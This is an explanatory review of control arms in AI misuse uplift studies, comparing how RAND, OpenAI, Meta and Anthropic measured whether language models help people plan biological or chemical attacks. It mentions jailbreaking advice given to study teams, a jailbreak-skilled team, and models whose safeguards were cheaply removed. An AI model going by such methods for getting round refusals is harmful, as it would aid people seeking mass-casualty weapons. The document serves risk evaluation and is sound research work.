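# Control conditions in studies of AI misuse uplift, 2023 to 2025

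## What an uplift study compares

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much better people perform a task when they have access to an AI model. In AI safety, the task is usually a step towards serious harm, such as planning a biological attack or breaking into a computer network, or a harmless substitute that requires similar skills. The models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. AI developers and governments use the results to judge how dangerous a new model might be and which safeguards it needs. Between 2023 and 2025, such studies came from the developers OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, the research institute RAND, Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, the UK government's AI Security Institute, the research organisation Active Site, and the data company Scale AI working with the biosecurity group SecureBio. Their findings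 ranged from no uplift to large uplift.

Uplift is the improvement in people's performance that comes from access to an AI model, measured against a stated baseline. Uplift studies compare two conditions. Participants in the model arm have the AI model, usually in addition to ordinary tools such as a search engine. Participants in the control arm attempt the same task without that model. The choice of what control participants are allowed to use instead can change the measured uplift, even when the model, task and participants stay the same.

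A control arm lets a study measure uplift by comparing what people managed to do, instead of judging the text a model produced. A chatbot transcript full of dangerous-looking advice does not show uplift, because the user might have found the same advice quickly with a search engine. The advice may also contain an error that a beginner cannot detect, or concern a step that was never the hard one. Even a capable model does little for someone who does not know what to ask it. Comparing results with a control arm accounts for all of these possibilities. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says in its draft guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), that experts who review a model's answers can spot potential risks, but that uplift studies generally give more reliable evidence.

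### Absolute gain and uplift ratio

Researchers report uplift in two main ways. The absolute gain is the model arm's score minus the control arm's. The uplift ratio is the model arm's score divided by the control arm's.

Suppose graders mark written plans out of 100, and the control arm averages 4 points while the model arm averages 12. The uplift ratio is 12 ÷ 4 = 3, and the absolute gain is 12 − 4 = 8 points. A headline writer could truthfully report either that the model tripled the average score or that people with the model still missed 88 of the 100 points on average.

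The ratio equals 1 plus the absolute gain divided by the control score. A gain of 8 points gives a ratio of 3 when the control arm scores 4, but only 1.16 when it scores 50. The control score also limits the highest possible ratio, which on a 100-point scale is 25 for a control score of 4 and 2 for a control score of 50. A ratio is therefore hard to interpret without the control score.

Averages can also hide the participants who matter most for security. If causing harm requires a nearly complete plan, one participant who scores 90 points may be more worrying than a whole group that improves from 4 to 12. NIST therefore suggests that analysts look closely at unusually high performers, even when the average improvement is modest.

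### Three possible baselines

Researchers can compare the model with at least three baselines: the person's own knowledge, the internet without AI, and the internet plus already public AI models. The table extends the invented example by changing only the control arm's resources. The model arm scores 12 in every row.

| Baseline | Question it suits | Control score | Absolute gain | Uplift ratio |
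|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own knowledge | What does AI add to what people have in their heads? | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| The internet without AI | What does AI add to ordinary search? | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| The internet plus public AI | What does this model add to what people already have? | 10 | 2 | 1.2 |

When a study compares performance with an AI model to what people can do from memory alone, the measured uplift includes help that a search engine would also have provided. Few real attackers would rely on memory alone, so researchers can learn little about risk from the result. A short knowledge test before the experiment can still help them interpret the other scores.

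An internet-only control group may search the web but may not use AI chatbots, so the study compares AI with no AI. This comparison helps show how far language models as a technology have changed what a novice can do. It is less useful for deciding whether to release a particular model. If a rival's free model already gives the same help, the new model may show large uplift over the internet while adding almost nothing to what someone who wants to cause harm can already do. The relevant comparison for a release decision is with public AI.

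The public-AI baseline also has a weakness, because it shifts as new models are released. If each new model raised scores by a factor of 1.2 over its predecessor, every study that used the previous generation as its control would report modest uplift, yet scores would roughly double after four generations. One of the 16 experts interviewed for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), all of whom had run or were running uplift studies, called this a "boiling frog" problem. A study that keeps an old baseline for consistency makes the opposite error, because it compares the model with conditions that no longer exist.

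Paskov and colleagues separate two terms that are often used interchangeably. A control condition is the comparison group inside one study. A baseline is the wider reference point that readers use to compare results across studies or over time. An internet-only control can be sound as an experiment and still be the wrong reference point for a particular decision. The interviewees described controls that varied widely. Some studies limit people to basic search or non-AI tools, while others give them human experts or alternative software. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had AI coding assistants, so uplift is "always relative to something". Studies also have to deal with leakage, which occurs when control participants use AI, either deliberately or through AI features in ordinary websites.

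### Different people or the same people

Researchers must also decide whom to compare. In a between-subjects design, different people form the control arm and the model arm, ideally by random assignment. With enough participants, differences in skill and motivation tend to even out, but in a small study a few unusually able people in one arm can produce an apparent effect or hide a real one. In a within-subjects design, the same people work both with and without the model. Each person serves as their own control, which removes much of the noise from differences in skill and allows a smaller sample. However, someone who has done a task with AI cannot forget the answer before repeating it without AI, so researchers need separate tasks of equal difficulty and should vary the order of the two conditions across participants.

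### Two early studies without an internet-only arm

Two 2023 studies by overlapping groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and SecureBio had no control condition.

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) reported a classroom exercise. Students without a scientific background, together with instructors, formed three groups of three or four. The groups were asked to find out whether chatbots could help non-experts cause a pandemic. Each group had one hour and one computer with access to several chatbots, including GPT-4 with a limit of 25 questions. Students could also use search engines on their own devices.

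By the end of the hour, the groups had the names of four candidate viruses, a general account of how scientists produce them, pointers to published methods, and suggestions for getting around obstacles a beginner would face. Soice and colleagues judged that an expert would have picked the same methods. They concluded that language models will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible, "even to people with little or no laboratory ...", as soon as scientists credibly identify them.

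The researchers described the exercise as qualitative, not as a rigorous experiment with detailed records, and based their paper on what the groups reported at the end of the hour. They also acknowledged that chatbots could not yet reliably guide a non-expert through the whole process. The students had already heard experts discuss biological risk, so they had some prior knowledge. Every group had both chatbots and search engines, so nobody can separate what the chatbots contributed from what the students could have found in an hour of searching.

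The other study did include a comparison, but of a different kind. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) examined what happens when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numerical values that make it up. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model cheaply. The researchers compared Llama-2-70B, whose weights Meta had released, with a safeguards-removed model, a version that answers dangerous questions instead of refusing them. An outside developer had produced that version for about $200. The researchers then trained it further on virology papers, which made no appreciable difference to its abilities.

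Seventeen people took part, ranging from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. They had one to three hours to work out whether someone could obtain a historical pandemic influenza virus, and the researchers told them to make their pretended malicious purpose obvious. Participants typed their questions into both models, used either model's answer to write the next question, and searched the web when needed. The researchers then checked the chat logs against a private list of the key information each possible route would require.

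The ordinary model almost always refused openly malicious requests, while the safeguards-removed model nearly always tried to help. All but one participant found the safeguards-removed model much more helpful. Nobody assembled all the information for any route, although one person came very close. When participants missed an item, the researchers asked the safeguards-removed model for it themselves, and in each case it could produce the information if they asked correctly. A model's answers are therefore a poor measure of uplift, because participants may fail to get information that the model can supply. Participants also lost considerable time to false statements and invented citations.

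Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of more capable models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents, however good the original safeguards were. Their results support part of that argument well, because removing the safeguards was cheap and effective. But comparing a model that refuses with one that complies measures the effect of the safeguards, not what either model adds to a search engine. The design also could not cleanly estimate each model's effect separately, because the same person saw both sets of answers and used them to decide what to ask next.

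### The objection from search

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) objected in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that the classroom exercise lacked "a critical baseline", a comparison with what people could learn from sources such as the internet. They framed the issue as one of marginal risk, the increase in risk that an AI model brings relative to the tools people already have. The same objection applies to the study of model weights, and the study's method strengthens it. Gopal and colleagues wrote that online resources and scientific publications held enough information to map several feasible routes, and they built their checklist by outlining those routes.

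They also anticipated the objection and had a reasonable reply. Their claim, they wrote, was that language models help people judge quickly whether an idea is feasible, by simplifying technical material and sparing them a search through many separate pages, not that models provide information people couldn't get elsewhere. People do routinely ask chatbots for things they could look up. More people may attempt an attack if it seems easier.

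This reply changes the question from whether the information exists online to whether a given person would find it, understand it and act on it in the time available. That seems the better question, but answering it requires an internet-only control group, which both studies lacked. Given the same one to three hours, such a group might have found most of the items on the checklist, or hardly any. The objection therefore leaves the size of the uplift unknown but does not show that it was zero. RAND and OpenAI added internet-only controls in the studies that followed.

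Peppin and colleagues concluded from the evidence available in December 2024 that the language models publicly available at the time did not meaningfully increase the risk of someone planning and conducting a biological attack, compared with internet access alone. This conclusion covers only those models, so later ones need their own comparisons. Peppin and colleagues added that access to information is only an early stage on the way to harm, because an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. A planning study scores written plans or answers, so it cannot test practical skill. A wet-lab study comes closer to testing it because participants carry out biological procedures in a laboratory.

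### Official and industry guidance

NIST published its guidelines as a second public draft in January 2025. The Digital Policy Alert entry *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* gives March 2025 as the end of the public consultation and lists no later stage. The guidelines are voluntary and concern marginal risk. NIST recommends that developers assessing that risk account for the tools already available to attackers, "such as existing models or other digital tools". Read literally, this suggests a baseline of the internet plus public AI.

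The draft's appendix on chemical and biological misuse is less definite. NIST describes uplift studies there as comparisons of people with and without model assistance, and gives internet use and bioinformatics software as examples of current resources for a baseline. A developer could reasonably read that as support for an internet-only control. The appendix also recommends a comparison with human experts, which suits a different question, whether AI brings a novice close to expert performance. NIST lists details that developers can disclose about an uplift study, including sample size, time limits, how participants were selected and measures against information sharing between groups. The tools the control group was allowed to use would fit only under "other relevant factors", although readers cannot interpret the result without knowing them.

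Industry guidance also allows more than one kind of control. In its classification of biological safety evaluations, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, defines controlled studies as comparisons with people who use "alternative resources or existing tools, such as internet search". It classes the study by Gopal and colleagues as red-teaming, an adversarial search for harmful behaviour in a model, rather than as a controlled study. In *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*, the Forum describes an internet-only control group for a wet-lab study it funds jointly with the non-profit Sentinel Bio.

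The experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested that researchers state which existing technology or way of working the AI model replaces and, where feasible, use standard sets of permitted tools for common settings. They also wanted researchers to choose the control based on the decision the study will inform.

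## Internet-only controls in attack-planning studies by RAND, OpenAI and Meta

In January 2024, RAND and OpenAI published the first biological planning studies with an internet-only control arm, and Meta followed in July with a study of chemical and biological attacks. In all three, experts graded what participants wrote. None of the three organisations found statistically significant uplift, meaning a difference larger than chance would readily produce.

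These results are out of date, because they came from models of 2023 and 2024 that later systems have surpassed. By 2025 RAND had published a much graver assessment, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which argued that newer models could already guide motivated users. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) later measured large uplift over an internet-only control. The early designs are still worth studying, because the control arm was only one of several features that could have produced a null result.

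### RAND's teams of three

RAND ran its study with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), 45 researchers from the two organisations formed 15 teams of three. Twelve teams made up the main comparison. Each played a malicious group planning a biological attack in one of four scenarios, which featured a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction trying to destabilise a region, and a private military company.

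In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a model called LLM A, and one had the internet and another called LLM B. RAND assigned the teams at random. It did not name the models, saying only that they were available in summer 2023.

Each team had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the task. RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone with language model experience. Every team, even those without a model, received a two-page introduction to AI assistants, with advice on writing prompts and jailbreaking (getting a model to answer questions it would normally refuse).

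All teams had to use English-language sources and could not use printed material or the dark web, the part of the internet that ordinary browsers and search engines do not reach. The model teams could use their assigned model only through a custom chat interface. The limits on sources may have favoured the model teams, because a model could have learned from books that the internet-only teams could not open.

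Mouton and colleagues do not say whether the internet-only teams could use public chatbots. They describe the control plans as written without the help of a language model, so they presumably meant to exclude chatbots, but ChatGPT was already publicly available in summer 2023. If some control teams used it, the study at least partly compared particular models with public AI.

Four experts in biology and four in security graded the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They scored the plans individually, met for two days to discuss their disagreements, and then submitted final scores. RAND combined the average biology and operational scores into a "viability" score using the geometric mean (the square root of their product). This reflects the idea that an attack needs both sound biology and a workable operation. A plan that scores 5 and 1 gets a viability of only 2.2, compared with 3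 for a plan that scores 3 on both.

| Scenario | Internet only | LLM A | LLM B | Mean of model teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 | 2.43 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 | 4.18 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 | 2.81 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 | 3.80 |
| Mean | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 | 3.30 |

Teams with access to a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than the internet-only teams (p = 0.64). Teams with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams, and teams with LLM B scored 0.56 points lower. None of these differences was statistically significant. No team produced a plan that the graders considered satisfactory.

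Model teams averaged lower than the control teams on the biology part of the viability score (3.38 against 4.13) but higher on the operations part (3.38 against 3.06). The most favourable result for a model was LLM A's gain of 0.88 points in operations (p = 0.14). One LLM A team earned a high operational score by outsourcing much of the difficult biology and concentrating on the rest of the plan. Mouton and colleagues found no conclusive evidence in the chat logs that the gain came from the model's output.

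RAND also added three teams to scenario 3, all with access to a language model. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third was skilled at jailbreaking but lacked biological or operational experience. RAND added it after noticing that other teams were struggling to get useful answers. It scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams.

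None of these three teams had a matching internet-only team. The jailbreaking team scored 1.67 points above the ordinary internet-only team in the same scenario, but that gap could reflect differences between the people on the two teams as well as access to a model. Four graders scored its plan instead of eight, and they did so without the group discussion. The other plans' scores fell by more than half a point on average after that discussion. Mouton and colleagues concluded from the chat logs and talking to the team that it had succeeded mainly by reading the scientific literature carefully. A similar team with only the internet might have done just as well.

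The low scores of the two inexperienced teams are equally hard to interpret. These teams did not reach the level of the main teams even with a model, but they might have done worse without one. Measuring uplift for beginners would have required beginners in the control arm too.

### The effect of one weak control team

With only four control teams, each team's score makes up a quarter of the control mean. The internet-only team in scenario 4 probably underperformed, as Mouton and colleagues suggested. It spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise, and it received the lowest biology score of the four control teams, although the graders considered scenario 1 the hardest biologically.

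The table below recalculates RAND's averages with each scenario left out in turn.

| Scenario left out | Internet-only mean | Model mean | Absolute gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.52 | 3.30 | −0.22 |
| 1 | 3.63 | 3.59 | −0.04 |
| 2 | 3.26 | 3.01 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 3.51 | 3.47 | −0.04 |
| 4 | 3.70 | 3.14 | −0.56 |

Without scenario 4, the control mean rises to 3.70 and the model mean falls to 3.14, so the gap grows from −0.22 to −0.56. The weak control team had therefore made the models look better, so it cannot explain why RAND found no uplift.

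The −0.56 figure is not a better estimate, because dropping a team after seeing its score is a poor way to analyse an experiment. The calculation mainly shows how sensitive the average is to a single team's score. If any one control team had scored a point lower, the overall result would have changed from −0.22 to +0.03. Mouton and colleagues estimated that their sample could detect a difference of about 1 point, so the study could easily have missed a real gain of half a point. They estimated that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times larger.

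They also judged that a team's make-up mattered more than whether it had a model. Matthew Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reached the same conclusion from the success of the jailbreaking team. He added that giving each plan a single score can hide differences in why plans fail. Two plans with the same score might have entirely different flaws, and a model might help with only one of them.

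A within-subjects comparison is less affected by differences between people. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a later study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights that included one. The study covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and most participants needed some science education, but not a completed degree in the relevant field. One group planned with a traditional search engine on the first day and revised its plans with a model on the second. Two other groups took part for one day, one with only the search engine and the other with the model from the start.

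Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift, which they define as a statistically significant improvement of meaningful size, only for radiological attacks. No group in their study revised its plans on the second day without the model, so an improvement between the two days could come partly from having more time to think. Comparing the group that started with the model to the people who started with search avoids this problem, but it assumes that both sets of people were equally able.

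### OpenAI's experts and students

In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 100 people worked alone. Fifty were biology experts with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 were at student level, with at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people from each group to the control arm and 25 to the model arm.

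Participants answered five questions that Gryphon Scientific wrote, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, from choosing an agent to releasing it. Each question concerned a different agent, so that nobody would learn the whole process for any one agent. Sessions lasted up to five hours. The median participant finished in just over three, and two people ran out of time.

Participants in the control arm could use search engines, online databases, articles and their own knowledge, but would be disqualified for using generative AI. Those in the model arm had the same resources plus GPT-4. Experts received a version with its safeguards removed, while students received the standard one. Neither version could browse the web or use OpenAI's data-analysis tool.

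Graders scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing who had used the model. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult participants found it. Experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 points higher on completeness than experts without it. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41 points. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons. Innovation scores were low in every group, and GPT-4 did not make participants measurably faster.

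The accuracy score could miss a model's help with later steps, because graders gave no credit for advanced steps if a participant left out an earlier step they depended on. OpenAI reasoned that failure at a basic step would prevent success later. But, as Walsh noted, someone who made one early mistake and got everything else right would score about the same as someone who got nothing right.

The completeness score, by contrast, may overstate how much people learned from GPT-4, because those with access to it wrote longer answers. OpenAI acknowledged that the internet-only group might have found the same details without writing them down.

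OpenAI also counted how many answers scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy, its threshold for increased concern. On almost every question, more people with GPT-4 than without it reached that level. The difference was not statistically significant, although OpenAI described the effect as moderately large for the experts' combined results.

Experts and students used different versions of GPT-4, so the larger gain among experts may be due to their expertise, the model version or both. OpenAI gave the version without safeguards only to experts for security reasons, and monitored them in person. It would have needed to give both versions to both groups to separate the two effects.

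The students had a median age of 25, and OpenAI considered them more educated and experienced than it had intended. About half of them used language models every day outside the study, while very few experts did. For those students, the internet-only condition removed a tool they normally relied on.

### The footnote on statistical significance

The dispute over OpenAI's result centred on its correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI compared the two arms on five measures, for five tasks and two groups of participants, which makes 50 comparisons if every combination counts. At the usual significance threshold of p < 0.05, 50 comparisons would produce 2.5 false positives on average if GPT-4 had no effect.

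The Bonferroni correction reduces the risk of false positives from multiple comparisons by dividing the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. For 50 comparisons, the threshold drops from 0.05 to 0.001. None of the differences in OpenAI's study were statistically significant after correction.

In footnote C, OpenAI said that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy and therefore made no correction. It is unclear from the footnote whether this applied to the experts, the students or both. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the footnote "extremely dubious". He considered the experts' gain of 0.88 points large enough to worry about, and pointed out that people with GPT-4 were more accurate in virtually every condition.

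Critics reasonably objected to the choice of test. Correcting for multiple comparisons makes sense when the goal is to find which tasks or skills improved across 50 comparisons. But the study's question was whether GPT-4 helped people find accurate information, and a single test of total accuracy fits that question better. A strict correction can also hide a real effect when each group has only 25 people.

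The uncorrected result still needs some caution, because OpenAI does not report choosing total accuracy as its main measure before seeing the data. A significant result is weaker evidence if researchers can pick the most favourable measure afterwards. OpenAI also used one-sided tests, which can detect only an improvement and make it easier to find one.

The result is best read as weak evidence that GPT-4 helped, particularly the experts who had the version without safeguards, rather than as evidence that the model had no effect. OpenAI took a similar view, writing that access to that version "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats". It also argued that standard statistical methods, which aim to avoid false alarms, are poorly suited to this subject because missing a real danger could be far worse than raising a false alarm.

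### Meta's model with search and a library

Meta reported its study in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the technical paper for its open-weight Llama 3 models. Teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Some teams had no formal training, and others had some training and practical experience in science or operations.

Control teams could use only the internet. Model teams could also use a Llama 3 model with far more tools than OpenAI had provided. The model could search the web, read PDFs, run Python code and use the calculation service Wolfram Alpha. Meta had also used a keyword search to collect hundreds of scientific papers in advance. The model could draw on these through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages and passes them to the model before it answers.

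Experts in biology, chemistry and operational planning scored four stages of each plan: acquiring an agent, producing it, turning it into a weapon and delivering it. They judged scientific accuracy, detail, and the chances of avoiding detection and succeeding. After a structured process to reduce disagreement, Meta combined the scores into one total for each plan.

Meta found no significant uplift overall, or in separate analyses of the two models it tested (with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters) and of chemical and biological scenarios. A hacking study in the same paper also found no significant uplift over the internet alone. Meta concluded that releasing Llama 3 posed a low risk of increasing the threat from chemical or biological attacks.

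Readers can do little to check this conclusion because Meta does not report the number of teams, average scores or p-values for the chemical and biological study. Meta says it ran a preliminary study and a power analysis, which calculates how many participants an experiment needs, to make sure its sample was large enough. But it does not report the size of the effect it planned to detect, so readers cannot tell whether Meta ruled out a moderate improvement or only a very large one.

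The model teams' assistant also came with hundreds of papers already loaded, while control teams had to find papers themselves. If the model teams had done better, the collection might have been part of the reason. Meta could have tested this by giving the control teams the same papers in a searchable folder. The lack of this control does not explain the null result, however, because Meta found no significant uplift even though the collection gave the model teams an advantage.

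### What "internet" meant

All three organisations described their control arms as having internet access, but the conditions differed considerably.

| | RAND | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 12 main teams of three | 100 individuals | Teams of two, number not reported |
| Time | Seven weeks, up to 80 hours each | Up to 5 hours | 6 hours |
| Control arm's sources | English-language internet, no dark web or print | Search engines, databases and articles | Internet resources |
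| AI in the control arm | No explicit rule reported | Banned, including AI in search engines | No explicit rule reported |
| Model's tools | Custom chat interface | No browsing or data analysis | Web search, paper collection and code |
| Model's safeguards | In place | Removed for experts, in place for students | Not reported |
| Average change with model | −0.22 on a 9-point scale | +0.88 for experts and +0.25 for students on a 10-point scale | Not significant, size not reported |

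Only OpenAI clearly described an internet-only control as one without chatbots or AI-generated search results, and its list of banned tools named Google's AI search feature. Six months later, Meta called its control "web-only" but did not explain how it treated AI features on ordinary websites. Gupta and colleagues later specified a "traditional search engine", which is clearer than "internet access" but does not specify which websites people could visit after searching.

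The time participants are given matters as much as the tools they are allowed to use. A RAND team had up to 240 hours to work on its plan, a team in Meta's study had 12, and a participant in OpenAI's study had 5. People with enough time can find and compare many sources without AI, so if a model's main benefit is speed, that benefit may disappear from a plan graded after seven weeks. One of RAND's LLM A teams said the model "just saves time" and that it offered nothing missing from the literature.

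This explanation has some support, but OpenAI measured speed directly and found no evidence that GPT-4 made people faster. Each task took about 20 to 30 minutes on average, and most participants had time to spare in the session. The study might have detected a time advantage with a tighter time limit or a longer task.

The internet-only condition was also a demanding comparison, because a model has less room to help when a search engine already leads to much of the necessary material. OpenAI found more dangerous information online than it had expected, including detailed methods and advice on solving problems. Mouton and colleagues likewise judged that the most troubling answers in their chat logs generally repeated information already available on the internet. The null results suggest that early chatbots did not make this material dramatically more useful to the people in these studies.

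None of the three studies included a group with a model but no internet. Peppin and colleagues noted that this leaves it unclear how well people would do with a model alone. Such a group would not represent a real attacker, who can also use a search engine, but it could help explain a null result. If people with only a model did as well as people with only the internet, the two might be substitutes. If they did much worse, the model probably had little useful information to offer, or refused to provide it.

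### Refusals and missing tools

A model's refusals can produce a null result regardless of what the control arm uses. If the model refuses every useful question, both arms have the same resources and differ only in the time participants wasted on the model.

A simple formula makes this clearer:

**observed gain = share of questions answered × gain if all were answered − cost of lost time**

As an invented example, suppose a model would improve a team's plan by 2 points if it answered every question. If it answers only half, and arguing with it lowers the plan's score by 0.3 points, the observed gain is 0.5 × 2 − 0.3 = 0.7 points. That is below the difference of about 1 point that the sample in RAND's study could detect. If the model answers nothing, the gain is −0.3 points, regardless of what the control teams could use. Real questions are not equally important, but the same reasoning applies.

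In RAND's chat logs, LLM A refused many detailed questions, and most of the teams using it said that this had pushed them back to ordinary search. One team told RAND that the model "was hard to even use as a research assistant" and that they had "defaulted to using Google instead", so they worked much like an internet-only team. It is therefore unsurprising that LLM A teams and control teams received similar scores.

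Refusals explain less about the low scores of the teams using LLM B. The model was more willing to discuss an attack, and one team said it could easily get around the safeguards, yet LLM B teams had the lowest average score. Mouton and colleagues suggested that these teams lost time repeating attempts, dealing with short answers and checking what the model had told them, or that they accepted false information without checking it. The LLM B team in scenario 1 was pleased with the model and felt it was getting the information it needed, but received the lowest score of the 12 main teams.

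In OpenAI's study, a keyword search found refusals or, in a few cases, technical errors in about 10% of students' conversations and about 1% of experts'. A second count, using GPT-4 to classify the responses, found a smaller difference, with refusals or errors in 28 responses to students and 17 to experts. OpenAI also observed that people with the standard version spent noticeable time trying to get around its safeguards. This may have reduced the students' gain, but it is impossible to say by how much because the two groups also differed in expertise.

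Meta does not report whether its participants used a model with its safeguards removed or how often the model refused. This omission matters more than it would for a company that keeps its models on its own servers, because other people can remove the safeguards once a developer releases a model's weights, as Gopal and colleagues had shown with Llama 2. If Meta tested only a model that refused dangerous questions, its study measured less help than the release would make available, and the null result is much less reassuring than if the model had answered freely.

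Missing tools could also have hidden some uplift in OpenAI's study. GPT-4 could not look anything up, so participants had to search for themselves and copy what they found into the chat. OpenAI acknowledged that browsing and data analysis could have made the model noticeably more useful. Missing tools cannot explain Meta's result, however, since Meta's model had access to search, documents and code.

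Some participants in OpenAI's model arm never sent the model a message, while others relied on it entirely and visited no websites. OpenAI kept all of them in the analysis, reasoning that real attackers would also decide for themselves which tools to use. The comparison therefore measures the effect of having access to a model, which may be smaller than the effect of using it well.

A standard model is the right choice for estimating how much a public chatbot helps someone who has to deal with its refusals, while a model without safeguards is better for estimating how much help it could give if the safeguards failed. Mouton and colleagues concluded that attack planning was "beyond the capability frontier" of the models available in summer 2023, though they acknowledged that they had not tested models without safeguards. For LLM A, that conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the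 model often refused to help. RAND found that teams using it gained no detectable advantage, but could not determine how much it would have helped if it had answered.

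## Anthropic's trials and how the control score sets the uplift ratio

Anthropic gave participants versions of its Claude models without safeguards, to avoid refusals. In 2025 it reported that people with some of these models scored more than twice as high as people with only the internet, whereas RAND, OpenAI and Meta had found no significant difference. Anthropic also used the ratio of these scores, called the uplift ratio, to help decide how strictly to protect a new model. A change of a few points in the control score can move the ratio across a threshold and so affect that decision.

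### Planning trials for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4

Anthropic reports its trials in system cards, which it publishes with new models to describe their abilities and safety tests. Participants drafted detailed plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a rubric.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials with its own employees and with outside participants from the company Sepal AI. Everyone had 12 hours over two days. The control arm had only "basic internet resources", and the model arm also had Claude.

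Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a similar trial with groups of 8 to 10 people. Anthropic contracted the participants through two companies, Sepal AI and Mercor, and gave them up to two days. Those with a model could also use Claude's research tools and its extended thinking mode, in which it reasons for longer before answering.

| Model and participants | Control score | Model score | Absolute gain | Uplift ratio |
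|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Sepal AI | 24% ± 9% | 50% ± 21% | 26 points | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic staff | 27% ± 9% | 57% ± 20% | 30 points | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25% ± 13% | 42% ± 11% | 17 points | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 25% ± 13% | 63% ± 13% | 38 points | 2.53 |

The rounded scores for the Claude 4 models give ratios of 1.68 and 2.52, so Anthropic presumably calculated its figures before rounding.

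Deloitte updated its rubric between the two rounds, and under the new version the uplift ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from about 2.1 to 1.53. Anthropic does not explain what changed or give the new scores behind that ratio. Without this rescoring, Sonnet 4 would appear to have helped people less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.

A high score also did not mean that a plan would work. One Anthropic employee with Claude scored 91%, but Anthropic reports that no participant in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet trials produced a convincing plan free of mistakes serious enough to make it fail. Everyone in the Claude 4 trial made such mistakes too. An uplift ratio of 2.5 therefore means that people with Claude earned 2.5 times as many marks as the control group, but it is weak evidence of how much more likely they were to succeed.

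Refusals may still have held down some of the earlier scores. Anthropic wrote in the system card that the model arm used Claude 3.7 Sonnet without safeguards. But according to a caption in Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team*, participants from Sepal AI used two preview versions, and Anthropic describes only one of them as designed to refuse less often. Anthropic's employees used either another preview version or the production version of the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

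### What Anthropic discloses about the control arm

Anthropic says little about what control participants could use beyond the phrase "basic internet resources." It does not say whether they could read paid journals or textbooks. Nor does it explain how it kept them from using chatbots or the AI summaries in search results, or whether anyone checked. In both cards, Anthropic adds that participants could use any software tools, but does not say whether this applied to the control arm.

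These details could move the control score in either direction. People with access to a university library might have written better plans, which would have raised the control score and reduced the ratio. Leakage would have done the same. A ban on everything except free web pages would have lowered the control score and increased the ratio.

Anthropic also does not report the participants' qualifications, how it assigned them to the two arms, or whether the graders knew who had used Claude. Any of these could have distorted the ratio, even if the rules about tools were clear.

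The Claude 4 trial appears to have used one control group for both models. Anthropic gives a single control score, and dividing either model's score by its uplift ratio yields about 25%. Sharing a control group saves money and makes Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 easier to compare, but any error in the control score affects both ratios. Anthropic does not say whether the revised ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet used that group's plans or those from the earlier round.

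Other developers disclosed even less. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven AI companies in July 2025 and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic.

Anthropic says it measures success against what people could achieve with the "tools available in 2023". Keeping the baseline fixed at one year prevents small increases in uplift from adding up unnoticed. But an internet-only control in 2025 does not quite recreate 2023, because the web had gained two years of material and people in 2023 could already use ChatGPT.

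The fixed baseline also doesn't measure how much Opus 4 helped beyond the AI that people already had. As a rough comparison, people with Opus 4 scored 1.5 times as high as people with Sonnet 4 (63 ÷ 42), so a control arm with a model as capable as Sonnet 4 would have reduced the ratio from 2.53 to about 1.5.

### How the control score changes the ratio

Anthropic judged that an uplift ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable, while a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. The next table keeps the model score at Opus 4's 63% and varies only the control score.

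| Control score | Absolute gain | Uplift ratio | Model score needed for a ratio of 2.8 | Model score needed for a ratio of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
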